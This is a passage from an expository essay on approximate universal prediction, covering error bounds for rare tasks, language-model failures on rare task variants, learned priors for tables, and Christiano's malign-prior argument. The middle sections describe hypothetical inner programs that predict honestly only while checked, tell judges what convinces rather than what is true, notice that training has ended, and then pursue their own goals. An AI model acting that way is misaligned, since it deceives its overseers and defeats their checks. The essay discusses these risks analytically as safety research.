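When C = 1, this is the average-case limit, η ln 2. If all the new weight falls on a single task, C = 1/w. For η = 0.01 and w = 2^(-20), the limit is then about 7,900, somewhat tighter than the earlier 11,500.

The theorem also applies to a family of related tasks. Suppose a family makes up 2^(-20) of the original training data, and the network's developers retrain it with 1 percent of the sequences drawn from that family. C is then at most 100. If the retrained network's gap from the new mixture is still 0.01 bits, the limit on the family's average excess falls from 7,900 to 8.9. The table shows the limits for other shares.

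| Family's share of the training data | Limit on excess for the family | Limit on excess for the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(-20) | 7,900 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

These limits are averages over the family. When the family's share is 1 percent, a task that makes up a thousandth of the family still has a weight of only 0.00001, so its own η/w is 1,000. The added data may also make the whole mixture harder to imitate, which would raise η.

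Li and Teng use the same calculation to explain why developers who fine-tune a network on new tasks often mix in some of the original training data. If 10 percent of the fine-tuning data come from the original tasks and the rest from the new ones, the limits are 3.2 for the original tasks and 0.17 for the new. Without any original data, C has no finite value for the original tasks, so the theorem sets no limit for them.

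The choice of reference machine also matters more for a network than for the exact predictor. Two universal priors built on different machines can give a task weights that differ by a factor of up to 4^c, where c is the number of bits by which the machines' measures of complexity differ. If c is 20, changing the machine adds an error on the order of 20 for the exact predictor. For a network with η = 0.01, the additional term is 4^20 × 0.01, or about 11 billion. The invariance theorem therefore gives a much weaker guarantee when the predictor is only approximate.

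Changing the training objective can also help. If the developers can label each training sequence with a category, they can measure the gap in each category separately and train the network to reduce the largest gap. A category's average excess is then at most ln 2 times its own gap, however rare the category is. The network doesn't need the labels after training.

Another option is to square each sequence's total log loss before averaging, so that a rare but very large loss counts for more. The approximation term then shrinks to the square root of η/w, about 100 instead of 10,500. However, η now measures the excess in the new objective, and the bound gains a term that grows slowly with sequence length. The best predictor under this objective gives more probability to unlikely sequences than the Bayesian mixture does, so its average log loss is higher.

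### Selecting one explanation instead of averaging

A learner can also predict from the single explanation that compresses the data best, a method known as minimum description length. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, study what happens when the learner's search for that explanation is imperfect. Each explanation has a score,

λ × (its own length in bits) + (its log loss on the data so far),

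where an explanation's length is log2(1/w) and λ sets the penalty for complexity. At each step, the learner predicts with an explanation whose score is close to the lowest.

If the chosen score is always within a fixed number of bits, S, of the lowest, and λ is at least 1, the total squared error is finite. The bound is proportional to

λ × 2^(S/λ) / w.

The error on a rare task can therefore be large even with a perfect search, because S = 0 still leaves the factor 1/w in the bound. Up to 1/w explanations may start with at least as much weight as the true one, and the learner may have to try and reject them one at a time. A mixture reduces the weights of many wrong explanations at once, so its error grows only with log(1/w). An imperfect search raises the bound further. A slack of 10 bits multiplies it by 1,024 when λ = 1, but only by 20 when λ = 10.

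With λ below 1, the learner can keep overfitting forever. Suppose it has seen 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and λ is 0.9. The explanation "fair coin" scores about 1,000 because it incurs one bit of log loss on every toss. An explanation that lists all the tosses has no log loss and is about 1,000 bits long, so it scores about 900 and the learner prefers it. Many such lists fit equally well, and a little slack lets the learner choose one that predicts the wrong result for the next toss with certainty. Li and colleagues prove that the total error can be infinite in this case.

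The total squared error can also be infinite at every λ if the slack is a percentage of the best score. On tosses of a fair coin, an explanation that gives heads a probability of 0.55 has a loss about 0.7 percent higher than that of the true explanation. A learner that accepts any score within 1 percent of the lowest could keep using this explanation indefinitely, adding 0.005 to its squared error with every toss. A developer who accepts a training loss within 1 percent of the best possible allows a similar error, because the number of excess bits permitted grows with the length of the sequence.

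### Finite data, short sequences and ordinary training

The results so far bound the gap on the full distribution, but a network learns from a sample. In the example with 2^20 codes, a training set of a million sequences has a 39 percent chance of containing no example of a given task. Li and Teng prove that the gap will probably be little more than the sum of the representation and optimisation errors, and that the probability of a larger gap falls exponentially as the number of training sequences grows.

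The expected gap can nevertheless be infinite. For example, suppose a learner must describe a fair coin either as always landing tails or as landing heads a quarter of the time. If all 20 tosses in its training data are tails, it chooses the first description and suffers an infinite log loss when heads appears. This happens only about once in a million training sets, but it makes the average infinite. Squared error avoids the problem because it can't exceed 2 per prediction. Li and Teng bound the expected average excess in squared error by

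representation error + optimisation error + A × n × e^(-bm)

for m training sequences of n symbols. The constants A and b depend on the data source, and in the proof b shrinks with the square of the probability of the rarest sequence. With the 2^20 codes, the proof guarantees nothing until m passes about 8 trillion, although a random sample of 15 million sequences would usually contain every code.

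Sequence length also limits the excess on any one task. The construction above needs more than 10,000 symbols. In a sequence of 256 symbols, only 236 follow the code, so the excess can't exceed 118. But damaging all 236 predictions adds only about 0.0002 bits to the gap, so a network with η = 0.01 could fail in this way on 44 tasks. The finite-data guarantee also assumes that test sequences are as long as the training sequences. Li and Teng leave longer sequences as an open problem, so the guarantee doesn't cover failures like those Grau-Moya and colleagues found when they tested transformers at four times the training length.

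Most importantly, the lower bound proves only that a bad predictor exists, and ordinary training may never produce it. For example, a network that learns to shift letters by any number of places would use the same computation for common and rare ciphers, so its error on the rare ones might be small.

Prediction errors may do more harm in a system that acts on its predictions than in one that only predicts. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) extends the analysis to agents and points out that errors can be concentrated on actions that were rare in the training data. A planner tends to choose such an action when the error makes it look better than it is. If an agent compares 1,000 plans and the network greatly overestimates the value of one, the agent will choose it every time, however rarely it appeared in training.

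### Rare versions of familiar tasks in language models

Researchers look for this pattern in language models by testing them on pairs of tasks that differ mainly in how common they are. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, then a leading model, in this way.

| Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 3 | 76% | Shift by 2 | 2% |
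| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse | 32% |

Difficulty doesn't explain the differences. Shifting letters by two places is no harder than shifting them by three, but Julius Caesar used a shift of three and many texts use the same one. In a large collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order. Ascending and descending order differed in frequency by a factor of only 1.5, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions.

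A low prior weight alone would not cause such failures in an exact Bayesian predictor. If a shift of two were 1,000 times rarer than a shift of three, the predictor would need about 10 more bits of evidence to recognise it. The prompt stated the shift and included a decoded example, which should supply far more than that. GPT-4's errors therefore look more like approximation errors concentrated on rare tasks, which the theory allows, than like correct inference from an unfavourable prior.

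Training models to reason step by step removed much of the accuracy gap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. It scored about equally on the common and rare versions, with 99.9 percent accuracy on second-letter acronyms. But it wrote far more intermediate text for the rare acronyms and ciphers than for the common ones, and the gap returned when the researchers made the sorting harder by using only words that began with "i".

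Newer models still do much worse on rare versions of more demanding tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11 percent in any of five obscure languages, even with the documentation in the prompt. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lists about 685,000 projects for Python and 2,028 for Brainfuck, the most common of the five. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands and no named variables, so the same program is harder to write in it than in Python.

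The models did much better when they could run and correct their code. In a follow-up on four of the languages, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, found that GPT-5.4 solved 99.7 percent of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 percent. For Brainfuck, both often wrote a Python program that generated the code. When the researchers prohibited this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. The models had succeeded largely by replacing a rare task, writing Brainfuck, with a common one, writing Python. Weaker models gained less from the same tools, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only about a quarter of the problems.

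A rare task can also closely resemble a common one that has a different answer. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that no trick was needed, and altered 29 other riddles in a similar way. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9 percent of the originals correctly and 50.7 percent of the altered versions. People answered 50.5 percent of the originals correctly and 80.5 percent of the altered versions. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong.

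The models answered without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold when they use it. This result is also weaker evidence of approximation error than the ciphers, because most texts that nearly match a famous riddle are followed by the famous answer. Even an exact predictor of internet text might therefore give some probability to the horse.

Smaller differences appear in ordinary reading. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, keeping the reasoning the same. All nine models tested, mostly smaller open ones along with Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the new details. The largest drop, on one type of question, was 15.7 percentage points. The models rarely gave the real-world answer, so they had not simply recalled it instead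 of reading the text.

These studies all have to estimate how rare a task was in training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoids this by inserting artificial tasks into the training text at known frequencies. When a task appeared once in each training batch, a frequency of about 2.4 × 10^(-7), larger models had a lower loss on it than smaller models with the same loss on ordinary text. The smaller models at first improved on the task at the same rate as the larger ones, but then levelled off. Networks that are equally good on average can therefore differ on a rare task after ordinary training. This experiment does not show whether the differences approach the theoretical worst case.

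## When a network can learn a better prior than the one it was given

A network that starts from a poor prior can find a better one as it learns. In 2020 Christiano argued that this is a safety problem, because the better prior may belong to a program with a goal of its own. His argument was about universal priors, but he thought it applied equally to neural networks because they can also represent a very wide range of explanations.

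### How a poor prior explains data indirectly

Christiano calls a prior P universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a positive constant c such that P(x) > c × Q(x) for every sequence x. P's total log loss then exceeds Q's by at most log2(1/c) bits. With enough data, any two universal priors therefore reach the same conclusions.

The limit of log2(1/c) bits can be large compared with the data. Christiano imagines a language in which programmers must write every character ten times before a program does anything interesting. A program that takes 1,000 bits in an ordinary language then takes 10,000. A shorter way is to write an interpreter, a program that runs code in another language. If an interpreter for the ordinary language takes 200 bits when written in that language, it takes 2,000 in Christiano's. It can then read the original 1,000-bit program without repetition, so the total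 is 3,000 bits.

| Program's length in the ordinary language (bits) | Written directly in the tenfold language | Written through the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 2,020 |
| 30 | 300 | 2,030 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 102,000 |

For the 1,000-bit program, the indirect version has 2^7000 times the weight of the direct one. A learner that needs this program bases nearly all its predictions on programs that begin with the interpreter. From then on, it compares explanations by their length in the ordinary language, which in effect changes its prior.

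With little data, the tenfold language leads to different conclusions. A learner using the ordinary language needs about 10 bits of evidence to prefer a 30-bit rule to a 20-bit one. A learner using the tenfold language needs about 100, because both rules are too short for the interpreter to save any bits.

An interpreter for a better programming language is harmless, but Christiano expects the best priors to come from reasoning instead. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its world could still infer that the world must allow it to exist, which rules out the great majority of programs and so gives the true explanation more weight. The agent could also consider, before seeing any data, which kinds of description are plausible.

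A universal prior includes programs that contain such agents. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 bits to specify, and its better prior shortens the description of the data by 20,000 bits. Describing the data through the agent then takes 15,000 fewer bits than describing it directly, so the program containing the agent dominates the predictions. Christiano gives no such estimates, but he thinks the indirect description would be shorter for realistic data. For example, he would expect a system with a universal prior, trained to answer informal questions, to find an agent that reasons about how people use language.

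### The standard of competitiveness

Christiano asks that a network's prior be as good as the limits of its learning process allow, judged by the prior that people would endorse on reflection. He thinks a network will never use that endorsed prior itself. A network fails his standard if it can learn a new prior that predictably outperforms the one it started with, because its limits then don't prevent it from using a better one.

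The tenfold language fails this test, but the ordinary language passes it against the same alternative, because adding an interpreter for a language already in use adds 200 bits without saving any.

The word "predictably" seems to exclude ordinary learning from data. A learner might start with equal weights on fair and always-heads coins and find, after a thousand coins, that nine in ten are fair. It now has a better prior for the next coin, but nobody could have known beforehand which way to change the weights. This differs from the tenfold language, whose fault is obvious before any data arrive.

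Measuring regret cannot detect this kind of failure, because the regret rule for mixtures keeps a universal prior's record good even when one program has taken over its predictions. Christiano's standard concerns which program is making the predictions, since that program determines how the prior answers new questions.

He also argues that a poor prior is unstable. Developers could try to stop a network from moving to a better one, but they would be working against whatever makes the better prior more accurate. He would rather give the network a prior that it would gain little by replacing.

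### Why an inner prior could be dangerous

One of Christiano's two worries is about questions whose answers nobody can check. People can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not of what she is thinking. During training, a program that reports its best estimate can score the same as one that reports whatever its judges will find convincing. The second program may be simpler, because it only has to model the judges. It would give unreliable answers to the questions people can't check.

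Christiano thinks this would also put people at a disadvantage. A plan's effect on human flourishing is hard to check, while its effect on factory output is easy to measure. If networks predict only the measurable effects well, they will be more useful to systems that pursue measurable goals.

His other worry is that a program can predict well because doing so serves an unrelated goal. Many goals would give an agent a reason to predict accurately while people check its answers and might alter or replace it. Once the checks stop, that reason disappears, and the agent might give answers that serve its own goal. Some of these goals may take fewer bits to specify than the goal of predicting accurately, and a prior that favours short programs would then favour agents with those goals.

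Christiano is unsure how serious either problem is in practice. He regards both as large theoretical obstacles and thinks there is a reasonable chance they will matter for real systems.

### Learned priors for tables

TabPFN, the prior-data fitted network for tables, shows how much a learned prior can improve on the bias of an untrained network. In *TabPFN-3.5*, Prior Labs (2026) used TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real data sets, to compare its latest version with models trained from scratch on each table. Ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven.

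| Model | Method | Elo rating | Training time per 1,000 rows (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Reads the table as input, with its parameters fixed | 1866 | 1.8 |
| RealMLP, tuned | Neural networks trained on each table | 1474 | 2,951 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Decision trees fitted to each table | 1404 | 417 |
| CatBoost, tuned | Decision trees fitted to each table | 1394 | 1,346 |
| RealMLP, default settings | Neural network trained on each table | 1217 | 10 |

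The tuned entries combine several versions of each model with different settings. The times leave out pretraining, which happens once.

TabPFN-3.5 has since lost its lead. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest of its three models ranks first on TabArena and seven other benchmarks. On TabArena, that model beat TabPFN-3.5 in 74 percent of comparisons but was about even with LimiX-2, another recent model. The best tuned networks and trees were more than 300 points behind even the smallest Kumo model.

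RealMLP and TabPFN-3.5 are both neural networks, but RealMLP starts from the bias of an untrained network on each table, while TabPFN-3.5 starts from a prior it learned from artificial tables. TabPFN-3.5's 392-point lead on these benchmarks suggests that a network can learn a much better prior than the one its architecture supplies. The benchmarks were not designed to test Christiano's argument, so applying the result to it is a matter of interpretation.

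They differ in more than the prior, however. If the prior were the only difference, TabPFN-3.5's lead should shrink as tables get longer and the data outweigh the prior. On TabArena, the lead instead grows from 341 points on the 36 smaller data sets to 685 on the 15 larger ones. Chance affects comparisons less on longer tables, which could account for some of the increase, but TabPFN-3.5 may also extract more from the same data than ordinary training does.

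More importantly, people supplied the better prior, unlike in Christiano's scenario. Qu and colleagues wrote a generator that draws a random network of causes and effects for each table and then adds flaws found in real records, such as a laboratory result that is missing unless the patient has a particular diagnosis. If a small set of decision trees can't predict a table better than guessing the average would, the generator usually replaces it. Prior Labs adjusted its own generator to produce more of the kinds of tables on which earlier models had done poorly. The networks learned the resulting priors, but they didn't have to discover that such priors would be useful.

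The advantage shrinks or disappears on some data unlike the artificial tables. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews evidence from 142 data sets. Pretrained table models did best on small and medium-sized tables whose training and test rows came from the same source, but trees and conventionally trained networks were competitive or better elsewhere. TabPFN-3.5 narrowed the gap, though tuned networks still led on very large tables, on predictions about later periods, and on groups absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital.

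Qu and colleagues found that their largest model also ranked lowest on new groups and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. It had trained on artificial tables with at most 60,000 rows. But it came first on scientific tables with thousands of columns, although it had trained on no more than 100, so a learned prior can sometimes be useful well outside the range of its training data.

### Using people's judgement as the prior

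Christiano's remedy, which he called learning the prior, is to let people's judgement determine how a system generalises from old data to new questions. People can't read billions of examples, so he proposes searching for a set of background notes, Z, that contains the lessons of the data in a form people can use. Z might include rules for extending trends, general assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities.

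The system looks for the Z with the highest value of

log2 Prior(Z) + the sum over the old data of log2 P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is the probability people give to the notes Z before they see the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give to answer y for question x if they accepted the notes. A network learns to imitate these judgements, so people only need to make a sample of them. Each judgement concerns the notes or a single example, so nobody has to consider the whole data set at once.

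Suppose every husky in a set of training photographs stands on snow, while later photographs also show huskies on grass. In one set of notes, a dog is a husky if the lower half of the picture is white. In another, huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like. The snow rule might fit the training labels slightly better, with a loss of 100 bits against 105 for the description. If people give the snow rule a prior of 2^(-30) and the description 2^(-10), then the snow rule's score, its base-2 log prior minus its loss, is −130, and the description scores higher at −115.

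In the final step, people use the chosen notes to label a random sample of the new photographs. A second network learns from their answers and labels the rest. It still has the usual biases of a neural network, but it doesn't have to handle the change from snow to grass, because its training examples come from the same new photographs and were labeled by people using the notes.

A few pages of notes would limit the system to what people can conclude from a few pages. Christiano therefore suggested that the notes, Z, could be as large as a library, with another network producing each part on request. People would judge the notes with help from AI systems. In one version, two systems would debate what the notes imply and cite short passages for a person to assess.

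### Objections to the remedy

Christiano pointed out that the search for Z must be almost as easy as training a network directly on the data, or developers will not use it. This is difficult because an ordinary network's parameters already hold a compressed version of what it learned, and Z has to compete with that. He later became less optimistic about compressing a huge Z into a smaller network and began to think Z would have to resemble the original network's structure. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, also expected Z to end up as something like network weights. The proposal would then require people to understand a network's internal workings, which it was partly meant to avoid.

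A very large Z is also hard to assign a probability to. If Z is a collection of statements, Prior(Z) could be the probability that all of them are true. For a thousand independent statements, each 99 percent likely, that probability is only about 0.00004. A single contradiction among the statements makes it zero. Real statements are not independent, so someone must also judge how they depend on one another.

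People can consider only a few statements at a time, and their judgements about small groups may not determine the probability that all the statements are true. For example, the statements "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" about the roll of a fair four-sided die each have a probability of 1/2, and each pair is true together with a probability of 1/4, but all three can never be true at once. If the third statement is "1 or 4" instead, the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three are true whenever the die shows 1.

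Irving's example shows why dividing the notes into separate topics would not help. A language model could produce a long series of statements that starts with a description of huskies and ends with the colour of ripe tomatoes. Each statement would differ only slightly from the one before, so there would be no natural place to divide the series.

Other researchers objected that training on a random sample controls only average behaviour. Suppose a network learns from 100,000 human answers and then answers a million questions, with a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous answer each time. The fault has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in the training sample and a 63 percent chance of causing at least one disaster in use. Christiano agreed that rare failures need a separate solution. In his view, the method contributes good answers to train on, and without them a developer could not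 get even average behaviour right.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who reviewed the proposal in 2020, thought it would let people read the notes and give the system an incentive to generalise as people do. Despite that incentive, a network could still have a goal of its own and imitate human answers only as a means to it. Shah thought that whatever methods prevent this might also solve the problem of unsafe priors, in which case developers might not need human-like priors. A more detailed analysis in 2022 likewise found no strong argument that the proposal rules out hidden goals. Even if the training questions are a random sample, a network might be able to tell from dates or other clues that training has ended.

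### Whether the best predictor would have a goal

The danger Christiano describes depends on goal-directed programs being among the simplest good predictors. Much of the debate is about an extreme case in which the universal prior contains whole simulated civilisations. The index *Malign Prior Arguments* on the forum LessWrong, last edited in February 2026, lists contributions from 2018 to 2025.

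Mark Xu gives a plain version of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Some universes have very short descriptions. A little code can produce complicated behaviour, as in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few fixed rules. Intelligent life might evolve in such a universe and simulate the observations of a learner elsewhere. These beings could then change what the learner's universal prior predicts by altering the simulation at an important moment.

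In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains why he came to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff induction does not assume that anything inside the world is computing its predictions, so it may assign a low probability to being attached to a robot or a brain. A program that describes the world directly must use extra bits to specify which part of the world the observations come from. A program that describes a civilisation's universe instead may save some of those bits, because a civilisation that cares about influencing decision-makers would already be looking for them. Wyeth reduces the question to whether the laws of the civilisation's universe take more bits to specify than a direct pointer to the learner.

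Wyeth also lists many conditions the civilisation would have to meet. It must evolve fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes more bits, and it must have enough computing power to run the simulations. It must also want to influence other universes, and it may need to coordinate with rivals that want something else. Its weight falls each time an expected intervention does not happen. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

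David Matolcsi reaches a similar practical conclusion in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). He imagines a superintelligent adviser that concludes, without using Solomonoff induction, that it is probably in a simulation. It then predicts the outcomes its presumed simulators would choose to show it. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is asking for bare probabilities instead of weighting each possibility by how much the decision would matter if it were true. He adds that this probably won't matter in the real world in the intermediate term.

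Simulated universes matter even less for neural networks, which have far too little computation to run one. A compact reasoner inside the network is a more relevant possibility. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one participant considered a version of Solomonoff induction that limits program length and running time. He argued that the shortest way to write a program is almost never a general predictor that runs it. Another replied that even a moderately complex world can take more bits to describe than many kinds of predictor.

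Both points fit the example of the tenfold language. An inner predictor makes a program longer unless its prior shortens the rest of the program by more than the predictor's length. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the original prior can be improved, which Christiano's standard measures.

The same participants disagreed about whether limits on total error rule out harmful inner programs. If a harmful program starts 50 bits ahead of every honest rival and otherwise predicts just as well, it can give the truth a probability of 1 in 1,000 five times before it loses its lead. It could make those errors when they matter most.

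Evidence from real networks gives some reason to doubt that a better prior must involve a goal. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another model for tables, cites a study of how such models work internally, in which Biloš and colleagues found that models with different architectures reached similar accuracy and made predictions by simple comparisons of similarity. Mingard's experiments also showed that what is simple for a network can differ from what is simple for a programming language, so an argument about the shortest programs may not apply to networks.

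However, predicting a missing entry in a table does not usually require a model of the person who will check it. Christiano's argument is strongest for systems that answer open-ended questions in ordinary language, where reasoning about people can improve the answers.

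## What it means to judge a network by a standard it cannot meet

Christiano's standard of competitiveness allows for a network's limits, because a network fails it only if it could have used a better prior. The approximation gap, η, instead compares a network with the exact mixture predictor, however much computation the mixture would need. Philosophers have a similar dispute about people, who also cannot follow all the rules of Bayesian reasoning.

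### Whether an unattainable standard is fair

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Bayesian rules seem to conflict with this principle because they require certainty about every logical truth, even those not yet proved. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of the philosopher Julia Staffel's work, points out that most people would understandably give an unproven theorem a probability of 0.5. Huber, in *Belief First*, argues that the principle makes normative epistemology a study of what ideal agents should believe. On one reading, this means that a person or a network is not at fault for falling short of the ideal.

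Carr argues in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* that the ideal rules do apply to people, even though people fail to satisfy them. On her account, a claim about what someone ought to do depends on a ranking of possibilities from best to worst and on which circumstances the speaker treats as fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6:00, and at 5:40 she is still an hour away. She ought to return them by 6:00, but she also ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims are true and both use the library's ranking, but only the second treats her lateness as fixed.

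Carr thinks that ideal and everyday standards of reasoning are related in the same way. After ten heads in the two-coin example, a network ought to give heads a probability of 0.996. This is consistent with saying that, if the network can process only the last three tosses, it ought to give 0.735, because three heads are then all the evidence it has.

On this view, we can use an ideal to rank performances that all fall short of it. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) defends the related position that rationality comes in degrees, so one imperfect reasoner can be more rational than another.

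Carr also discusses the economist Amartya Sen's objection to ideals in political philosophy. A hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Likewise, a developer can compare two networks' log losses on the same data without knowing the mixture's loss. But the mixture's loss shows how much a network could still improve. On two tosses of the earlier coins, a network that always answers 0.5 loses only 0.02 bits more than the mixture, so almost none of its 2-bit loss is avoidable. If every coin always landed heads, the mixture would lose nothing, and the network could avoid all 2 bits.

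Carr defends the ideal by arguing that every less demanding standard depends partly on convention. People excuse one another for limited memory and slow calculation, but not for overconfidence or bias, which are just as widespread. She finds no sharp, principled line between the failings people excuse and those they don't. Developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to excuse a network for its size, its training budget or its training method.

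### Distance from coherence

*Unsettled Thoughts* argues that it helps to be closer to perfect rationality even if nobody can reach it, because less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. It adds that, on suitable measures of distance from the ideal, these benefits grow as the distance shrinks.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Then 60 cents is a fair price, by the forecaster's own probabilities, for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the guaranteed loss is one measure of how incoherent the forecaster's probabilities are.

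Accuracy is another way to measure how far the forecaster falls short of the standard. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth, counting what happens as 1 and what doesn't as 0, so lower is better. With both probabilities at 0.6, the forecaster scores 0.52 whatever the weather. Reducing both to 0.55 improves the score to 0.505 and halves the guaranteed loss. Reducing both to 0.5 improves the score to 0.50 and removes the loss.

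Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* describes Staffel's general result that, for any incoherent probabilities, some adjustment toward coherence is certain to improve accuracy and reduce exposure to Dutch books. Not every adjustment does this. If the forecaster keeps 0.6 for rain and lowers the probability of a dry day to 0.4, the forecast becomes fully coherent, but its score on a dry day worsens from 0.52 to 0.72. Konek thinks Staffel's defence of coherence needs a small change.

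Distance from coherence and the approximation gap measure different things. A forecast of 0.99 for rain and 0.01 for no rain is coherent but can still be badly wrong. The gap, η, measures the distance from one coherent predictor, the mixture for a chosen prior. It matches the benefit of approximating that predictor more closely exactly only if tasks occur as often as the prior assumes.

### Errors that cancel

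Staffel's measures compare a reasoner's final probabilities with ideal ones. Developers usually work on the components that produce those probabilities, and correcting one component can make the final probabilities worse.

Economists know this problem from the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. An ideally efficient economy meets several conditions at once. If one cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. For example, a polluting monopoly usually produces less, and so pollutes less, than competing firms would. If nobody controls the pollution, breaking up the monopoly to restore competition may do more harm than good.

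The same can happen inside a predictor. Suppose explanations A and B are equally likely at the start, so the right prior odds are 1:1, and the evidence favours A by 8:1. The right probability for A is then 8/9, or 0.89. Suppose a network instead starts from odds of 4:1 in favour of A and treats the evidence as favouring A by only 2:1. Multiplying these gives 8:1, so its answer is still right. If its developers correct only the prior, the odds become 2:1, the probability for A falls to 0.67, and the expected log loss rises by 0.19 bits.

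The errors cancel only when the evidence favours A. If the network also treats 8:1 evidence for B as 2:1, it does badly in those cases.

| Version of the network | Probability of A when the evidence favours A | Probability of A when the evidence favours B | Average extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Only the prior corrected | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Only the use of evidence corrected | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
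| Both corrected | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |

The averages weight both kinds of evidence equally. With that weighting, either correction helps overall, although each makes the network worse when the evidence favours A. If more than about 80 percent of the developers' test cases have evidence for A, correcting the prior will increase the average loss.

Carr describes a case in which obeying Bayes' rule is a mistake. As a simplified example of a rule for imperfect reasoners, she suggests that someone with an unreasonable prior should adopt the beliefs that a reasonable prior would give after all the evidence, instead of updating their own prior in the usual way. Suppose a learner gives "always heads" a weight of 0.001 when 0.1 would be reasonable, with the remaining weight on a fair coin. After three heads, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.504 that the next toss is heads, while Carr's rule gives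 0.735.

Bringing a real network closer to the Bayesian ideal in one respect can make its predictions worse. Cooling the posterior breaks Bayes' rule but can compensate for a poor prior, so a developer who restores the rule without improving the prior may get worse predictions. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on many regression tasks did well on new tasks because they failed to memorise the training tasks. Training them to come closer to the exact Bayesian answer for those tasks would have removed this advantage, unless the developers also supplied more varied tasks.

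Carr gives a different reason why the second-best option need not be the closest to the best. She considers a fictional reasoner who leaps straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, yet most people would call it irrational without intermediate steps. In Carr's explanation, people depend on one another's conclusions and cannot check every possible leap, so they settle on a manageable set of shared rules that excludes some perfectly reliable ones.

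When developers repair one layer of approximation and the loss rises, the repair may be correct but have exposed an error in another layer. Testing each suspected correction alone and then both together can reveal this. In the example, making both corrections restores the answer of 0.89 and fixes the cases in which the evidence favours B.

### The best program for a given machine

In defending Solomonoff induction, Ebtekar and colleagues excuse a learner for lacking information but not for lacking computing time.

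Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), propose a standard that does. A perfectly rational agent responds to its observations in the best of all possible ways, even if no machine could work out the response in time. Russell and Subramanian also reject the weaker aim of a program that would find the right answer eventually, since a chess program of this kind might take 10^50 times too long. They recommend bounded optimality, which compares only programs that a given machine can run. For a machine M, the bounded-optimal program is the program l with the highest value of

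the sum over all environments E of p(E) × V(l, M, E).

Here p(E) is the probability of meeting environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the score that program l gets in E when it runs on M. The score accounts for delays, because the environment may change while the program is computing.

Suppose a machine can run one of two procedures. One takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5 points, and the other takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, and an unfinished procedure scores nothing. The quicker procedure finishes before the deadline half the time, so it averages 0.25 points. The slower one finishes 30 percent of the time and averages 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the slower procedure is better, averaging 0.455 points against 0.375.

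Russell and Subramanian applied the idea to a simulated mail sorter that had to read each address before the next letter arrived. At about six letters a minute, a sorter that ran a well-chosen sequence of procedures and acted on the best one finished in time did about 7 percent better than a sorter with the same computing power that ran only the best single procedure.

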